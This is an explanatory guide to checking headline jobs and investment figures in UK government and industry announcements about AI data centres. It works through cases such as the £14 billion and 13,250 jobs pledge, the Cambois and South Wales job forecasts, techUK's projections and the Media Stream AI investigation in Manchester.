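# Checking the headline statistics in government and industry AI announcements

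## What is a headline AI statistic, and what counts as holding up?

When governments and companies announce AI projects, they usually lead with a number, such as jobs created, money invested, tonnes of carbon saved or people trained. That number is the headline statistic. Reporters repeat it, often within hours, and many readers see nothing else from the announcement. Checking it takes some arithmetic, but most of the work is finding out what the publisher counted. A data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI systems, can bring 50 jobs or several thousand, depending on whether the count includes builders, suppliers and nearby shops.

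One British announcement shows most of the difficulties. On 13 January 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written for ministers. The press release, the UK Government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), quoted the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and included the line "£14 billion and 13,250 jobs committed by private leading tech firms" near the top. The firms were Vantage Data Centers, an American company that builds and runs data centres; Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power for AI; and Kyndryl, which manages IT systems for other businesses.

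### Where the two numbers came from

Further down, the release has a short paragraph on each firm, and a reader can almost rebuild the totals from these. The money comes from only two firms, and the release gives no sum for Kyndryl, although the government listed it among the three that had "committed to £14 billion". The job figures add up to 750 fewer than the announced total, and the missing 750 are in a statement that Nscale (2025) published the same day.

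| Firm | Money | Jobs | Kind of job | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage | over £12 billion | over 11,500 | over 10,000 in construction | a decade for the construction jobs; none given for the money |
| Nscale | $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) | 750 | 500 in construction, 250 running the site | three years |
| Kyndryl | none given | up to 1,000 | software engineering and AI | three years |
| Total | £14 billion | 13,250 | about four in five in construction | mixed |

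The total adds a minimum ("over 11,500") to a maximum ("up to 1,000"), so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum itself. It also adds jobs that last three years or more to jobs that end when construction finishes.

Provenance is the chain of sources from a published number back to whoever first produced it. Here the chain runs from the newspapers to the government and then to the three firms. For Vantage's 11,500, by far the largest part of the number, it stops there because the figure came with no method or list of sites. Other chains are longer. Mandala's *From suppliers to servers* (2026), a study of what large data-centre investors do for British businesses, carries a notice that Microsoft commissioned it. A minister who quoted a figure from it would be quoting an economics consultancy whose client had an interest in the answer.

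Wording tends to get firmer as a number is repeated. The government's paragraph about Vantage says the firm "plans to invest", but the headline describes the plan as a commitment, and Fortune (2025) reported that the three companies "had committed to spending" the £14 billion. A pledge is a stated intention to spend or build, possibly with no contract behind it. Vantage's £12 billion was a pledge, since Construction Enquirer's *Trio of tech giants unveil 14bn AI data centre building plans* (2025) reported that the plans depended on planning permission and on dates for connection to the electricity grid.

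Numbers can also be mislabelled when they are repeated. In the January release, the government described the £14 billion as an addition to £25 billion that companies had "announced at the International Investment Summit", a government event in October 2024. But the summit's release, the UK Government's *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres*, puts that day's announcements at £6.3 billion. The £25 billion was the running total for data centres since the government took office in July 2024, and the January release describes it correctly a few paragraphs later.

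Investment figures differ in what they cover, too. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, such as a data centre's buildings, chips and transformers, and excludes running costs such as electricity. Amazon's cloud business, also quoted in the January release, plans to spend £8 billion over five years on "building, operating, and maintaining" British data centres. That total combines capital and running costs, so it is not directly comparable with a figure for construction alone.

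### Which jobs, and whose

Economists sort the jobs from a project into three groups. Direct jobs are at the site, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs are those that workers in both groups support by spending their wages, for instance at a nearby café. Permanent jobs are the ones that remain after construction ends. Bridgend County Borough Council's planning report on Vantage's largest British site, a former Ford engine plant in South Wales, lists 600 full-time-equivalent jobs on site once the campus is running (two half-time workers make one) and 350 in the supply chain. During construction, which the council expected to last at least 15 years, there would be about 1,500 on site and 865 at suppliers. The report gives no figure for induced jobs, though elsewhere in it the officers suggest that the project could trigger "tens of thousands of direct, indirect and ancillary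 jobs".

Those four figures add up to 3,315, well short of 11,500, even though they cover what the Welsh Government (2025) described as Vantage's biggest investment in the programme. Other sites may account for part of the difference, since the company also expects to add capacity at Newport and Bro Tathan, according to Trade & Invest Wales' *Vantage expands AI investment*. A different way of counting builders may account for the rest. If 1,500 is the average number on site over 15 years, the same work could also be counted as 22,500 job-years, or as 7,500 people employed if the contractor replaced the whole crew every three years.

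The jobs figure for another large project by the same developer is much smaller. In November 2025, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Vantage Data Centers to Invest $2 Billion* (2025) put the new jobs at 50 at full capacity. That is 25 jobs per billion dollars, against roughly 770 for the British pledge. The gap is more likely to come from the Virginia figure leaving out construction workers than from Virginia's data centres being thirty times better automated. Whether construction workers are counted also affects jobs per megawatt, the ratio of workers to electrical capacity that forecasters use.

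The verb in a jobs claim also matters. The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, a later release in the same style, says the zone will "support" more than 3,400 jobs, which could include jobs at suppliers and shops and jobs that already exist. The Scottish National Investment Bank put the figure for the two data centres covered by the new financing at around 600 construction jobs and about 100 permanent ones.

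None of the British job figures subtracts workers who would leave another employer to take the new posts, so they are best read as gross. A net figure subtracts such losses. For example, a firm that closes an office of 300 people and reopens it across town can announce 300 gross jobs even though it has created no net jobs.

### What was already on the way

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy or deal credited for it. If a company would have built one data centre anyway but builds two because of a new planning rule, the additionality is one data centre. The January headline ended with "following AI Action Plan", but the dates give only weak grounds for crediting the plan. According to Baxtel's *Vantage*, an entry in a directory of data centres, Vantage bought the Bridgend site in May 2024, two months before the government took office. Data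 Center Dynamics' *Vantage buys former Ford engine plant in Wales for data center campus* quoted a company spokesperson at the time on "a future long-term development". The council received a request about the environmental assessment that August, and Vantage held a public exhibition in November. The Welsh Government had been working with the company since 2020.

A second case is a £250 million campus in London. Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced in September 2025 that the campus would open at the end of the month, and one of its executives said it was among the plans the Prime Minister had referred to in January. Builders had almost certainly started on the 18,000-square-metre data centre well before the policy, which came out only eight months before the opening.

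This does not reduce the additionality of the £12 billion to zero. Vantage submitted its Bridgend application only in May 2025 and had approval by October (Smith, 2025, *Plans approved for new data centre at former Ford engine plant*). A government that promises quicker planning decisions and grid connections may well get a project sooner, or a larger one. But Vantage owned the site and had started the planning process before the plan, which counts against crediting the plan with the whole Bridgend project.

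### Three kinds of claim

The January headline contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the firms have committed the money, the second is a forecast that the jobs will exist, and the third is a causal claim that the plan contributed.

The evidence for a statement about the past or present is a record made at the time, such as a contract, a land title, a payroll, or a count with a stated definition. For example, the government wrote that Nscale had "signed a contract to build" a data centre at Loughton in Essex, while Nscale said it had confirmed the project by purchasing a site. A signed document would show which description is right, or whether both are.

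A forecast has no such record yet. A checker can examine the method, the assumptions and the forecaster's past performance, and can later check the outcome if the forecast came with a date and a definition. Conditions need particular care because they are easily lost when a forecast is repeated. The January release also has an estimate, based on work by the International Monetary Fund, that AI could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year to Britain over a decade, if the country fully embraces the technology and realises all the gains. Fortune reported that AI "could be worth £47 billion", leaving out both the "up to" and the condition.

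Causal claims are the hardest to support, because the evidence has to include what would have happened otherwise. A comparison group is usually the best available substitute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that in the six years after a business gets its first public research grant, its employment grows by 21% relative to similar firms without support. The comparison makes this evidence about the grant's effect, but its strength depends on how similar the firms were, since businesses that win grants may already have been growing faster. The committee had also asked how the department would measure private investment linked to public spending on AI. Kendall listed patents, publications, private investment and job creation as possible measures for research programmes in general, but none specific to AI.

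A statement from a company that benefits from the policy is much weaker evidence. In the October 2024 release, the head of CyrusOne, a data-centre developer, said the government's decision to class data centres as critical infrastructure gave the company "the confidence to continue its expansion in the UK". By that account the expansion was already under way, and a chief executive quoted in a minister's press release is unlikely to say that the minister's decision made no difference.

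### Five verdicts

A claim is accurate if the records support it and a reader who takes its words in their ordinary sense will believe something true. The claim that Nscale announced a $2.5 billion investment over three years is accurate because Nscale made that announcement on the same day. The verdict covers only the announcement, and whether Nscale invests the money is a separate question.

A statistic gets the verdict "accurate but misleading" when it is right under some definition but leaves the ordinary reader with a false belief. Suppose a council answers 100 letters a month. Eighty are simple and take 5 days each, and 20 are difficult and take 30 days each, so the average is 10 days. The council buys an AI system, uses it only for the simple letters, and finds that they still take 5 days. It announces that letters handled with AI "now take 5 days, against an average of 10 before."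 The announcement is accurate, but it suggests that AI made replies faster, when nobody gets an answer any sooner.

The January release has a milder case. The government said it was taking forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. This is a coverage figure, a count or share of people, sites, firms or actions said to be reached, trained, equipped or completed. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the detailed response issued the same day, marks recommendations 13 and 21 "Partially agree" and, for recommendation 24, on copyright and data mining, records only that a consultation had begun. "Take forward" can cover all of these, but a reader would probably think ministers had accepted all 50. Since this verdict rests on a judgement about readers, whoever gives it should be able to name the false belief readers would form.

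A claim is inaccurate when the evidence contradicts it, as with the £25 billion "announced at" the summit. It is not yet due when its date has not arrived. Kyndryl (2025) promised its Liverpool jobs over three years from February 2025, so nobody can check that forecast before early 2028, and even then ten jobs would satisfy "up to 1,000". Nscale's site was due to be running by the end of 2026. That date is now in serious doubt because Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, has withdrawn (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*) and grid power has slipped to the 2030s, though Nscale remains committed to the project (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

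The last verdict, uncheckable, applies when an outsider cannot get the definition, date or record needed to test a statistic. It does not mean the statistic is false. Vantage's figure of 11,500 jobs is uncheckable, but would become checkable if the company published a list of sites and a method.

### Why the numbers run large, on both sides

Publishers have reasons to prefer the biggest figure they can defend. Ministers launching a policy want immediate proof that it is working, and pledges are the only proof available that early. Companies that still need planning permission and power, as Vantage did that January, benefit from looking like major employers. Adding three firms' plans together is easy, and the people who announced the total may have moved on by the time anyone can test it.

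Critics also have incentives to find fault. A campaigner or a newspaper gets more attention for a failed promise than for a number that turned out to be about right, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong has little to publish. For example, a critic could easily mislead readers by dividing two published figures, Vantage's £12 billion and the 600 permanent jobs at Bridgend, to claim that each job costs £20 million. The £12 billion covers the whole country, while the 600 jobs are at a single site.

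## Which claims can an outsider check, and with what records?

An outsider can usually check whether something exists now, such as a building, a payroll or a sale. Forecasts can't be checked until the date they refer to, and checking a claim about causes takes a comparison that few outsiders can set up. The same method works for a minister's number and a critic's. O'Malley (2026), in *The Guardian's data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, complained that some of the newspaper's claims were "not exactly wrong" but lacked context, in effect calling them accurate but misleading.

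### The procedure

1. Copy the exact wording, with its date, and save the page. Publishers edit web pages, and one changed verb can turn a statement about the present into a plan.
2. Trace the number to whoever first produced it. If five newspapers and two directories took it from one press release, it has one source.
3. Restate it as a proposition that could turn out to be false, with a quantity, a unit, a place, a period and a baseline (the level before the change).
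4. Find a record that the claimant does not control. A second press release does not count.
5. Do the arithmetic.
6. Put any discrepancy to the publisher and ask for a reply, with documents.
7. Date the verdict, since a site that is empty in April may be running by December.

Restating a claim in a testable form is often the slowest step. Suppose a minister says a scheme "will bring 5,000 jobs to the region". One testable version is that employers at the site will have 5,000 more full-time-equivalent staff on 31 December 2030 than on 31 December 2025. Another is that 5,000 people, including builders, will have worked there at some point. One could be true and the other false, so a checker should ask the publisher which it meant.

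Tracing a figure to its source can take several requests, as the campaign group Foxglove found when it followed a claim of 4,000 jobs at Cambois, Northumberland, from ministers to the county council. The trail can also stop at the first document. In January 2026 the UK Government published an infographic with the figure "£68 billion investment pledged since January 2025". It cited only "DSIT Analysis, 2026", which refers to work by the government's own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

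The company's reply matters because there may be an innocent explanation. After a YouTube video led to speculation about its empty site in Stockport, the data-centre company Kao Data said in its *Response to YouTube Video* that it had bought the land in 2023, demolished a concrete works and was waiting for electricity, due in late 2027. This is the company's own account, but an outsider can check the purchase in the land register, the demolition in the planning file, and the power date with the network company.

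### The records

| Type of claim | Best independent record | Who can obtain it | Delay | Strongest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Staff numbers in the employer's filed accounts; business surveys for an area | Anyone | 9 to 21 months for accounts; most of a year for surveys | Accurate or inaccurate for one employer's staff; usually uncheckable for induced jobs |
| Investment | Accounts, securities filings, land titles | Anyone | Weeks for listed companies; 9 to 21 months for private ones | Accurate or inaccurate for money spent; not yet due for a dated pledge |
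| Construction | Planning file, site visit, satellite images | Anyone | Days to weeks | Accurate or inaccurate on the day of the check |
| Emissions | Metered electricity use, multiplied by the grid's average emissions | The operator and its supplier; outsiders only if one of them releases it | About a year | Accurate or inaccurate for electricity, if the readings come out; usually uncheckable for emissions a product supposedly prevented |
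| Savings | Spending before and after, with a comparison group | Government auditors; others by freedom of information request | A month for records; a year or more for an evaluation | Accurate or inaccurate with a comparison group; otherwise uncheckable |
| Coverage | The raw count and its definition | Anyone, by freedom of information request, if a public body holds it | About a month | Accurate, inaccurate, or accurate but misleading |
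| Product performance | A test of the same version on cases the seller has not seen | Anyone with access to the product; some regulators can demand the seller's data | Weeks to months | Accurate or inaccurate for the version tested |

Planning files are usually the quickest to get. Councils put them online for free, and they often include floor area, building dates and expected staff, as Bridgend's did. But permission only allows a developer to build. The property data firm Search Acumen counted planning permissions in South Oxfordshire, where the government had designated its first AI Growth Zone (an area where it promises data centres faster planning and power) in January 2025. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that the council granted one relevant permission in 2025, against five in 2024. The counts are small, and few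 projects could have gone from designation to permission within the year, so this is weak evidence that the zone failed and slightly better evidence that it had not yet sped anything up.

Local planning files will also cover a smaller share of the industry. Ministers plan to let large data centres opt into the national process for major infrastructure, and Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, calculated that most new capacity will bypass local planning. A checker would look for those projects' documents at the Planning Inspectorate. *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), is a good starting point for policy, planning routes and energy use.

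Land registers identify who owns a site. Anyone can buy a copy of a title in England and Wales for a few pounds, and the copy often includes the price paid. Most leases of seven years or less do not appear in the register, so it may not show a firm that rents a unit for a short term.

Company accounts are better evidence than announcements because directors can face penalties for false accounts, but they are published late. British private companies normally have nine months after their year-end to file, and new companies get longer. *Company Overview for MEDIAI RESEARCH LTD (15593436)*, from the public register at Companies House, shows that this small Salford firm was incorporated in March 2024 and had its first accounts due in December 2025, 21 months later. Small firms can leave out their turnover but must give their average number of employees. Listed companies report much sooner, often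 every quarter, and their securities filings include capital expenditure. They seldom divide it by site or even by country, so a filing can show that a company spends on the scale it claims without confirming a particular British project. For national totals, an outsider can compare the claim with official estimates of spending on digital infrastructure.

The tax authority knows how many people each employer pays, but publishes only totals. The Business Register and Employment Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), collects staff numbers and locations from employers, but confidentiality rules prevent the ONS from publishing individual firms' answers. An outsider can therefore use the survey to check whether jobs in a district rose after a data centre opened, but not which employer added them.

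A data centre cannot open without power, so the date of its grid connection is a good test of its announced opening date. *UK government does not know what datacentres are being used for* (Neill, 2026) reports that 315 data-centre projects were waiting to connect in September 2026. A place in that queue shows only that a developer has asked for power. An outsider often has to get a site's connection date from its planning file or from the developer.

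A freedom of information request is a legal demand that a public body release a record it holds. British bodies normally have 20 working days to answer. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026), dated 28 May, answers a request made on 28 April for the Lanarkshire growth zone's application and correspondence. A contested request can take far longer. Words + Numbers' *Freedom of Information in the news* (2026) describes a journalist who asked in February 2021 for names connected with pandemic contracts. The government released the last of them more than five years later, after a tribunal and a further appeal.

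The replies come from public bodies, which are sometimes the claimants. They are still useful because officials usually wrote the records before anyone questioned the number, and destroying a record to prevent its release is a crime. One reply changed the meaning of a large figure. The government had said that a growth zone in North East England would attract up to £20 billion, and the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked what the figure was. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, reported the department's answer that it was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. Neither source is neutral, since EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report and the group calls for a pause on new zones in *Zoned Out*, but the description of the £20 billion came from the department.

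The law covers only records that a public body holds. Neill reported that when a requester asked DSIT who was using the country's largest data centres and for what, it replied that it did "not hold the requested information". Without that information, it would be hard for an outsider to test any claim about how much British computing power goes to AI research or to British firms.

### The Manchester data centres

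An investigation in April 2026 used most of these steps to check one company's claims. Media Stream AI (MSAI), founded in Manchester by Chris Kenna, claimed on its website that a data centre in Salford and four others were already online. It also said it had bought 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from Lenovo. Reporters from the non-profit Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the local news outlet The Mill spent several weeks on these and other claims, and published the results in the Bureau's *He says he's built 'sovereign AI' data centres across the UK* (2026) and The Mill's *Is Chris Kenna Manchester's first AI billionaire in the making*.

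Media Stream AI's *Canal-Side AI Data Centre*, which appears to be an August 2025 copy of the company's site, describes the facilities in the present tense, with canal water already removing heat from the computers. After the Bureau put questions to Kenna, the company reworded many of its claimed achievements as targets. A later reader without a saved copy could have concluded that the company had only ever described plans.

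Other publications had carried the company's account, but none was an independent source, so they do not confirm its claims. Baxtel's directory entry, *Media Stream AI (MSAI)*, repeats the claim of a £50 million investment in Salford, and Data Center Map's *Media Stream AI* describes the company as a builder of data centres in partnership with Lenovo.

The reporters then consulted people and records outside the company. Salford council had never received a relevant planning application. At the address, The Mill's reporter found an empty building on offer as retail space, and a receptionist next door had never heard of the firm. An unannounced visit to the Dundee site found an unoccupied warehouse, although a worker nearby had recently heard that someone was leasing it as a data centre. Lenovo said it had not sold MSAI any GPUs. The Canal and River Trust, which oversees the canal, said it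 had authorised nobody to use the water for cooling, though a property agent had made an initial enquiry.

An outsider could also check some of the claims by comparing dates and doing simple arithmetic. According to MSAI's website, its data centres had been running since 2024, but CorpSignals' *Media Stream Ai Limited*, which republishes company register data, gives the company's founding date as 13 February 2025. MSAI also claimed 400 jobs and a £15 million annual payroll. Those figures are consistent, at £37,500 a job, but that doesn't make them true, and both seem to be wrong. The Bureau found that MSAI had recruited for only a handful of posts and had never paid two of its engineers.

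Kenna replied that the Salford centre would open in two months and that nothing was visible there because MSAI was building its portable units elsewhere, with Lenovo and Nvidia. He said it needed no planning permission because it would hold only 70 GPUs, with most of the 10,000 now going to Dundee, and that the canal scheme was still under negotiation. He acknowledged that the two engineers had gone unpaid and said the company meant to pay them. As evidence for contracts he valued at more than $1 billion, he sent details of a non-binding agreement. He did not respond when the Bureau asked for proof of committed funds. He said of the website, "I apologise for false advertising."

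This reply has some merit, because the lack of an application proves little if a site really needs no permission. But a data-centre specialist told the Bureau that even portable units would have to be on site by then, for weeks of testing, to open in two months. The same specialist estimated that equipment for a 10,000-GPU project would cost around £450 million, or £45,000 per GPU. At that price, 70 GPUs would cost about £3 million, a small part of the £50 million claimed for Salford, though that figure also covered a robotics lab and a production facility.

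The claim that the Salford data centre was online was inaccurate when the Bureau published on 11 April 2026, as Kenna's reply confirmed. The claim about Lenovo was almost certainly inaccurate too. Lenovo had some reason to distance itself, since two of its managers had spoken at MSAI's launch, but it would know whether it had made the sale, and Kenna produced no proof of purchase. The evidence is thinner for Liverpool and Durham, where the reporters saw no sign of data centres but described no visits. Kenna's new opening date of June 2026 was a forecast that only a further visit could test. It followed earlier dates of December 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

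Company accounts would not have helped, because on the usual timetable MSAI's first accounts were not due until November 2026, seven months after the investigation. Site visits and phone calls to supposed partners are faster, and a local newspaper can afford them.

### What blocks a check

The Manchester audit depended on Lenovo's willingness to answer. Many companies decline to discuss their customers, and if Lenovo had declined, nobody outside the two firms could have checked the GPU purchase, because freedom of information law does not cover contracts between private companies. Public bodies can also withhold a record if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, unless the public interest in release is greater. In the United States, a Senate report has examined how non-disclosure agreements keep the terms of data-centre deals private.

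If a statistic's terms are undefined, a checker may find a good record and still not know whether it counts the right thing. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Worried about data centres near you* gave the number of data centres operating in the UK as 555. In November, *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) gave 602. Britain is unlikely to have opened 47 in three months, so the difference probably reflects different counting rules, for example for small server rooms or several buildings on one campus, rather than rapid growth. Departments' own definitions can be just as unclear. Content Design London's *What 6 FOI requests reveal about government campaign websites* reports inconsistent evidence from departments on how they measure the success of sites such as the government's £4.1 million AI Skills Hub.

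An outsider can't show that a spending figure is late if it has no end date. The £68 billion in the government's infographic starts from January 2025, but the line gives no date by which companies will have spent it. If they have spent £10 billion by 2030, ministers can still say the rest is coming. Kao Data's date of late 2027 for power in Stockport is much riskier to publish, and more useful, because a checker can see whether it was met. A checker can ask the publisher of an undated figure for a date and report any refusal.

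### When the benchmark is weak

Checkers often compare a claim with official statistics, which government statisticians produce under a published code of practice. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation accredits those that meet the code's standards of trustworthiness, quality and value. On 24 June 2025 it withdrew accreditation from the estimates of employment in Britain's digital sector, which are the obvious benchmark for a claim about technology jobs.

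DSIT itself asked for the accredited status of its Digital Sector Economic Estimates to be suspended. Its chief statistician, Evans (2025), wrote that samples had become too small for reliable estimates, and the regulator agreed the same day in Humpherson (2025), *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for Digital Sector Economic Estimates*. The numbers come from the Annual Population Survey, in which the ONS interviews households and scales up their answers to the whole population. When fewer people respond, each answer stands for more workers, so a few replies can move the total. In an October 2023 email about the related Labour Force Survey, an ONS deputy director wrote that the sample for one industry had "collapsed to only five individuals". The email was released under freedom of information law and reported by Uhlig in *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals'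 ONS internal emails reveal*.

DSIT's *Economic Estimates* (2025) put digital jobs at 1.89 million in 2023 and 1.77 million in 2024, a fall of 120,000 and the first in ten years. The margins of error were about 90,000 for 2023 and 75,000 for 2024. If the two samples are independent, the margin on the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two margins, or about 117,000, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 240,000. This margin covers only sampling error, not any bias from the kinds of people who stopped responding.

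The margin for 2024 alone is more than five times the 13,250 jobs that ministers announced in January 2025, so this series could not show those jobs even if all of them appeared. Most of them would be missing anyway, because DSIT defines the digital sector by industry codes that leave out construction. Critics would face a similar problem if they cited the estimated 39.6% drop in digital jobs held by people aged 16 to 24 as evidence of AI's effect on young workers, because this group accounts for less than a tenth of an already small sample.

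DSIT warned in its technical report that the codes, which date from 2007, do not accurately identify newer industries such as AI. An AI company may be filed under general computer programming, while a hospital's AI team counts as health care. DSIT also noted that trends in the ONS survey of employers had differed substantially from those in its own figures since the pandemic. It thought the employer survey probably captured employment more accurately, but kept the household survey because it covers the self-employed and gives details such as workers' ages.

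The 2025 decision was supposed to be temporary. In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford told the regulator in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that the ONS would not seek to regain accreditation for statistics from either household survey. Response to the Labour Force Survey had returned to roughly pre-pandemic levels, but the ONS had cut the extra sample and the interviewers for the Annual Population Survey. The regulator changed the status of the digital-sector series from suspended to cancelled. In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, Humpherson wrote that the change did not reflect doubts about the statisticians' trustworthiness or the quality of their work. The replacement survey will most likely take over in November 2027, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026). For a claim about one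 company's staff, the company's filed accounts are a better test than any of these surveys.

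## Do the promised jobs appear?

Most of the AI data centres that British ministers have promised are not running yet, so nobody can count their staff. But outsiders can check who produced a jobs forecast and compare it with staffing at existing data centres. Campaign groups, a think tank and three American senators tried this in 2025 and 2026. The forecasts looked unreliable, and so did a few of the critics' own numbers.

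### From a developer to a minister

Ministers claimed that a data centre being built in Cambois, a village on the Northumberland coast, would create 4,000 jobs. The developer is QTS, an American company owned by the investment firm Blackstone. When Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked for the source of the figure, the government named Northumberland County Council. Foxglove then sent the council a freedom of information request, and the council named QTS, which had been trying to persuade it to approve the project. QTS is the only organisation known to have calculated the figure.

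The forecast has some value, since QTS knows its own plans better than anyone else. But a developer seeking permission gains from a high figure, and there is no sign that anyone between QTS and the minister checked it.

The government also based its jobs figure for South Wales on Cambois. On 20 November 2025 it announced that an AI Growth Zone in South Wales would create "more than 5,000 new jobs for local communities over the next decade". Foxglove asked where the number came from, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained its method in *Our response to your freedom of information request* (2025). Officials started with 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational jobs at Cambois, scaled these up because the Welsh zone would have far more electrical capacity, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to 1.6 to account for knock-on jobs elsewhere.

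The reply leaves out the scaling factor, but the other numbers imply it was about two. Cambois has 1,600 direct jobs on this count. Multiplying by 1.55 gives about 2,500, so officials must have roughly doubled that to reach 5,000 for Wales. The Welsh total would then consist of about 2,400 builders, 800 permanent staff and 1,800 jobs at suppliers, shops and so on. For Cambois itself, the department's method gives about 2,500 jobs, not the 4,000 that ministers had announced.

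This assumes the usual convention, in which a multiplier of 1.5 means one direct job plus half a job elsewhere. If officials meant one and a half jobs elsewhere for every direct one, Cambois does come to about 4,000. But the scaling factor would then be only 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with the "significantly higher capacity" they gave as the reason for scaling.

Officials also compared their result with published estimates. One came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which found that a typical data centre employs 1,688 local workers during construction and supports 157 jobs afterwards, or 9% as many. (The link in the reply ends in a tag that marks links copied from ChatGPT, so an official may well have found the report with the chatbot.) Similarly, *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reported that some US sites may employ fewer than a tenth as many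 people once they open. The share in the department's figures for Cambois is 33%, so its estimate of 400 later jobs looks high.

### What the 4,000 contains

In March 2026 the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS) broke the 4,000 jobs down into 1,200 construction jobs, 2,700 indirect and induced jobs, and 100 permanent jobs at the data centre itself, according to The Independent's *Ministers accused of using ‘hugely inflated’ jobs figures for data centres* (2026).

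The £10 billion growth zone in Northumberland that APRS described is almost certainly the Cambois project. The total is the same, the construction figure matches the one in the department's reply, and that reply cites an article about a £10 billion Blackstone scheme. The newspaper dated the zone to 2024, before the growth zone programme began, so it probably meant the original investment announcement.

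That leaves two figures for permanent jobs on one site, 100 and 400. The lower figure might cover only QTS's own staff, and the higher one might add people whom QTS's customers would station there, but this is a guess. Permanent jobs are only 2.5% to 10% of the headline figure.

The government replied that the report "fundamentally misrepresents" how economists count jobs for major infrastructure. A spokesperson said it had "never claimed that thousands of people will work inside a data centre" and that its totals included construction, supply chains and the wider economy. Counting those jobs is reasonable if the announcement says they are included. But most people who read "new jobs for local communities over the next decade" would expect lasting jobs near their homes, and about half of the South Wales total appears to be construction work.

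APRS, which wants a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (the very large ones that cloud and AI companies use) in Scotland, also looked at northern Virginia. It found that data centres there created three jobs for every $100 million invested, against 168 in manufacturing. The data-centre figure is plausible, because the Virginia project described earlier created 2.5 jobs per $100 million (50 jobs for $2 billion). The charity's explanation for the British totals is weaker. Its director, Kat Jones, suggested that officials must be assuming each job creates up to six more. The department had already disclosed a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6 for South Wales, a quarter or less of what Jones supposed.

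### How a multiplier works

An employment multiplier is the total number of jobs divided by the number of direct jobs. Economists calculate it from an input-output table, which lists how much each industry buys from every other.

Suppose a data centre buys 30p of supplies from British firms for each £1 of its output, and every firm in its supply chain does the same. The total output is £1 plus 30p plus 9p plus 2.7p and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about £1.43. With many industries, the sum becomes x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is the original spending, A is the table of purchases per pound of output, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1) and x is the resulting output of each industry. Economists then multiply each industry's output by its jobs per pound. A Type I multiplier includes jobs in the original industry and its supply chain, while a Type II multiplier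 also includes induced jobs.

The multiplier is total jobs divided by direct jobs, so a business with very few staff gets a large multiplier. If a data centre employs 50 people and its spending supports 100 jobs elsewhere, the multiplier is 3. A factory that employs 500 people and also supports 100 jobs elsewhere has a multiplier of only 1.2, even though it accounts for 600 jobs and the data centre for 150.

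*Annex I* by techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, lists Type II multipliers from earlier studies that range from 1.45 to 22.4. The largest comes from a study by Google and Deloitte of Loudoun County, Virginia. The multiplier also depends heavily on the area covered. For a data centre in Havering, in east London, the consultancy Oxford Economics calculated a multiplier of 1.45 for the local area and 3.28 for the whole country. The national figure is higher because much of the supply chain lies outside the borough.

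A multiplier is legitimate when it covers the same area as the claim and is applied to a count of direct jobs that excludes suppliers. Construction needs separate treatment because its knock-on jobs end when the builders leave. The method also assumes that suppliers can always find more workers. That may be roughly true in a district with high unemployment, but where electricians are scarce, a data centre's electricians will mostly come from other projects, and the multiplied total wrongly includes them as new jobs. "Supports" is therefore more accurate than "creates", although few readers will notice the difference.

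### Techuk's 40,200 and Verdant's 10,400

In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how many jobs data centres would create in Britain over ten years. The department replied in a written answer that it had made no specific estimate. It cited techUK's forecast of 40,200 more people working directly in data-centre operations by 2035, plus 18,200 in construction.

TechUK built the operational figure from two estimates of the staff at an average data centre. A member of its Data Centre Council suggested 20, reasoning that a site needs three or four people per shift, two or three shifts a day, and some administrators. The other estimate, 88, is the number of employees at the data-centre company Equinix divided by its number of sites, which may well include people who work in its offices. TechUK took the midpoint, 54, and divided it by 6.35 megawatts (MW), the midpoint of two estimates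 of average capacity, 5.7 and 7 MW. The result is 8.5 direct jobs per megawatt.

The annex does not show the final calculation, but its assumptions reproduce the forecast almost exactly. TechUK estimated that Britain had 450 data centres, which would provide 24,300 jobs at 54 staff each. If the number of jobs grows by 15% a year, techUK's rate for demand, it reaches about 113,100 after 11 years. At 10.5% a year, one of techUK's two rates for supply, it reaches about 72,900. The difference is 40,200 jobs.

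If techUK did it this way, the "additional" jobs come on top of those created by a decade of fast growth, and the forecast for all new jobs from today is much higher, at nearly 89,000. The forecast also assumes that staff numbers rise in step with capacity. TechUK listed that assumption among the method's limitations, and the shift pattern behind its lower estimate shows why it is doubtful. Larger sites need more technicians, but some roles, such as reception, don't grow in proportion to capacity.

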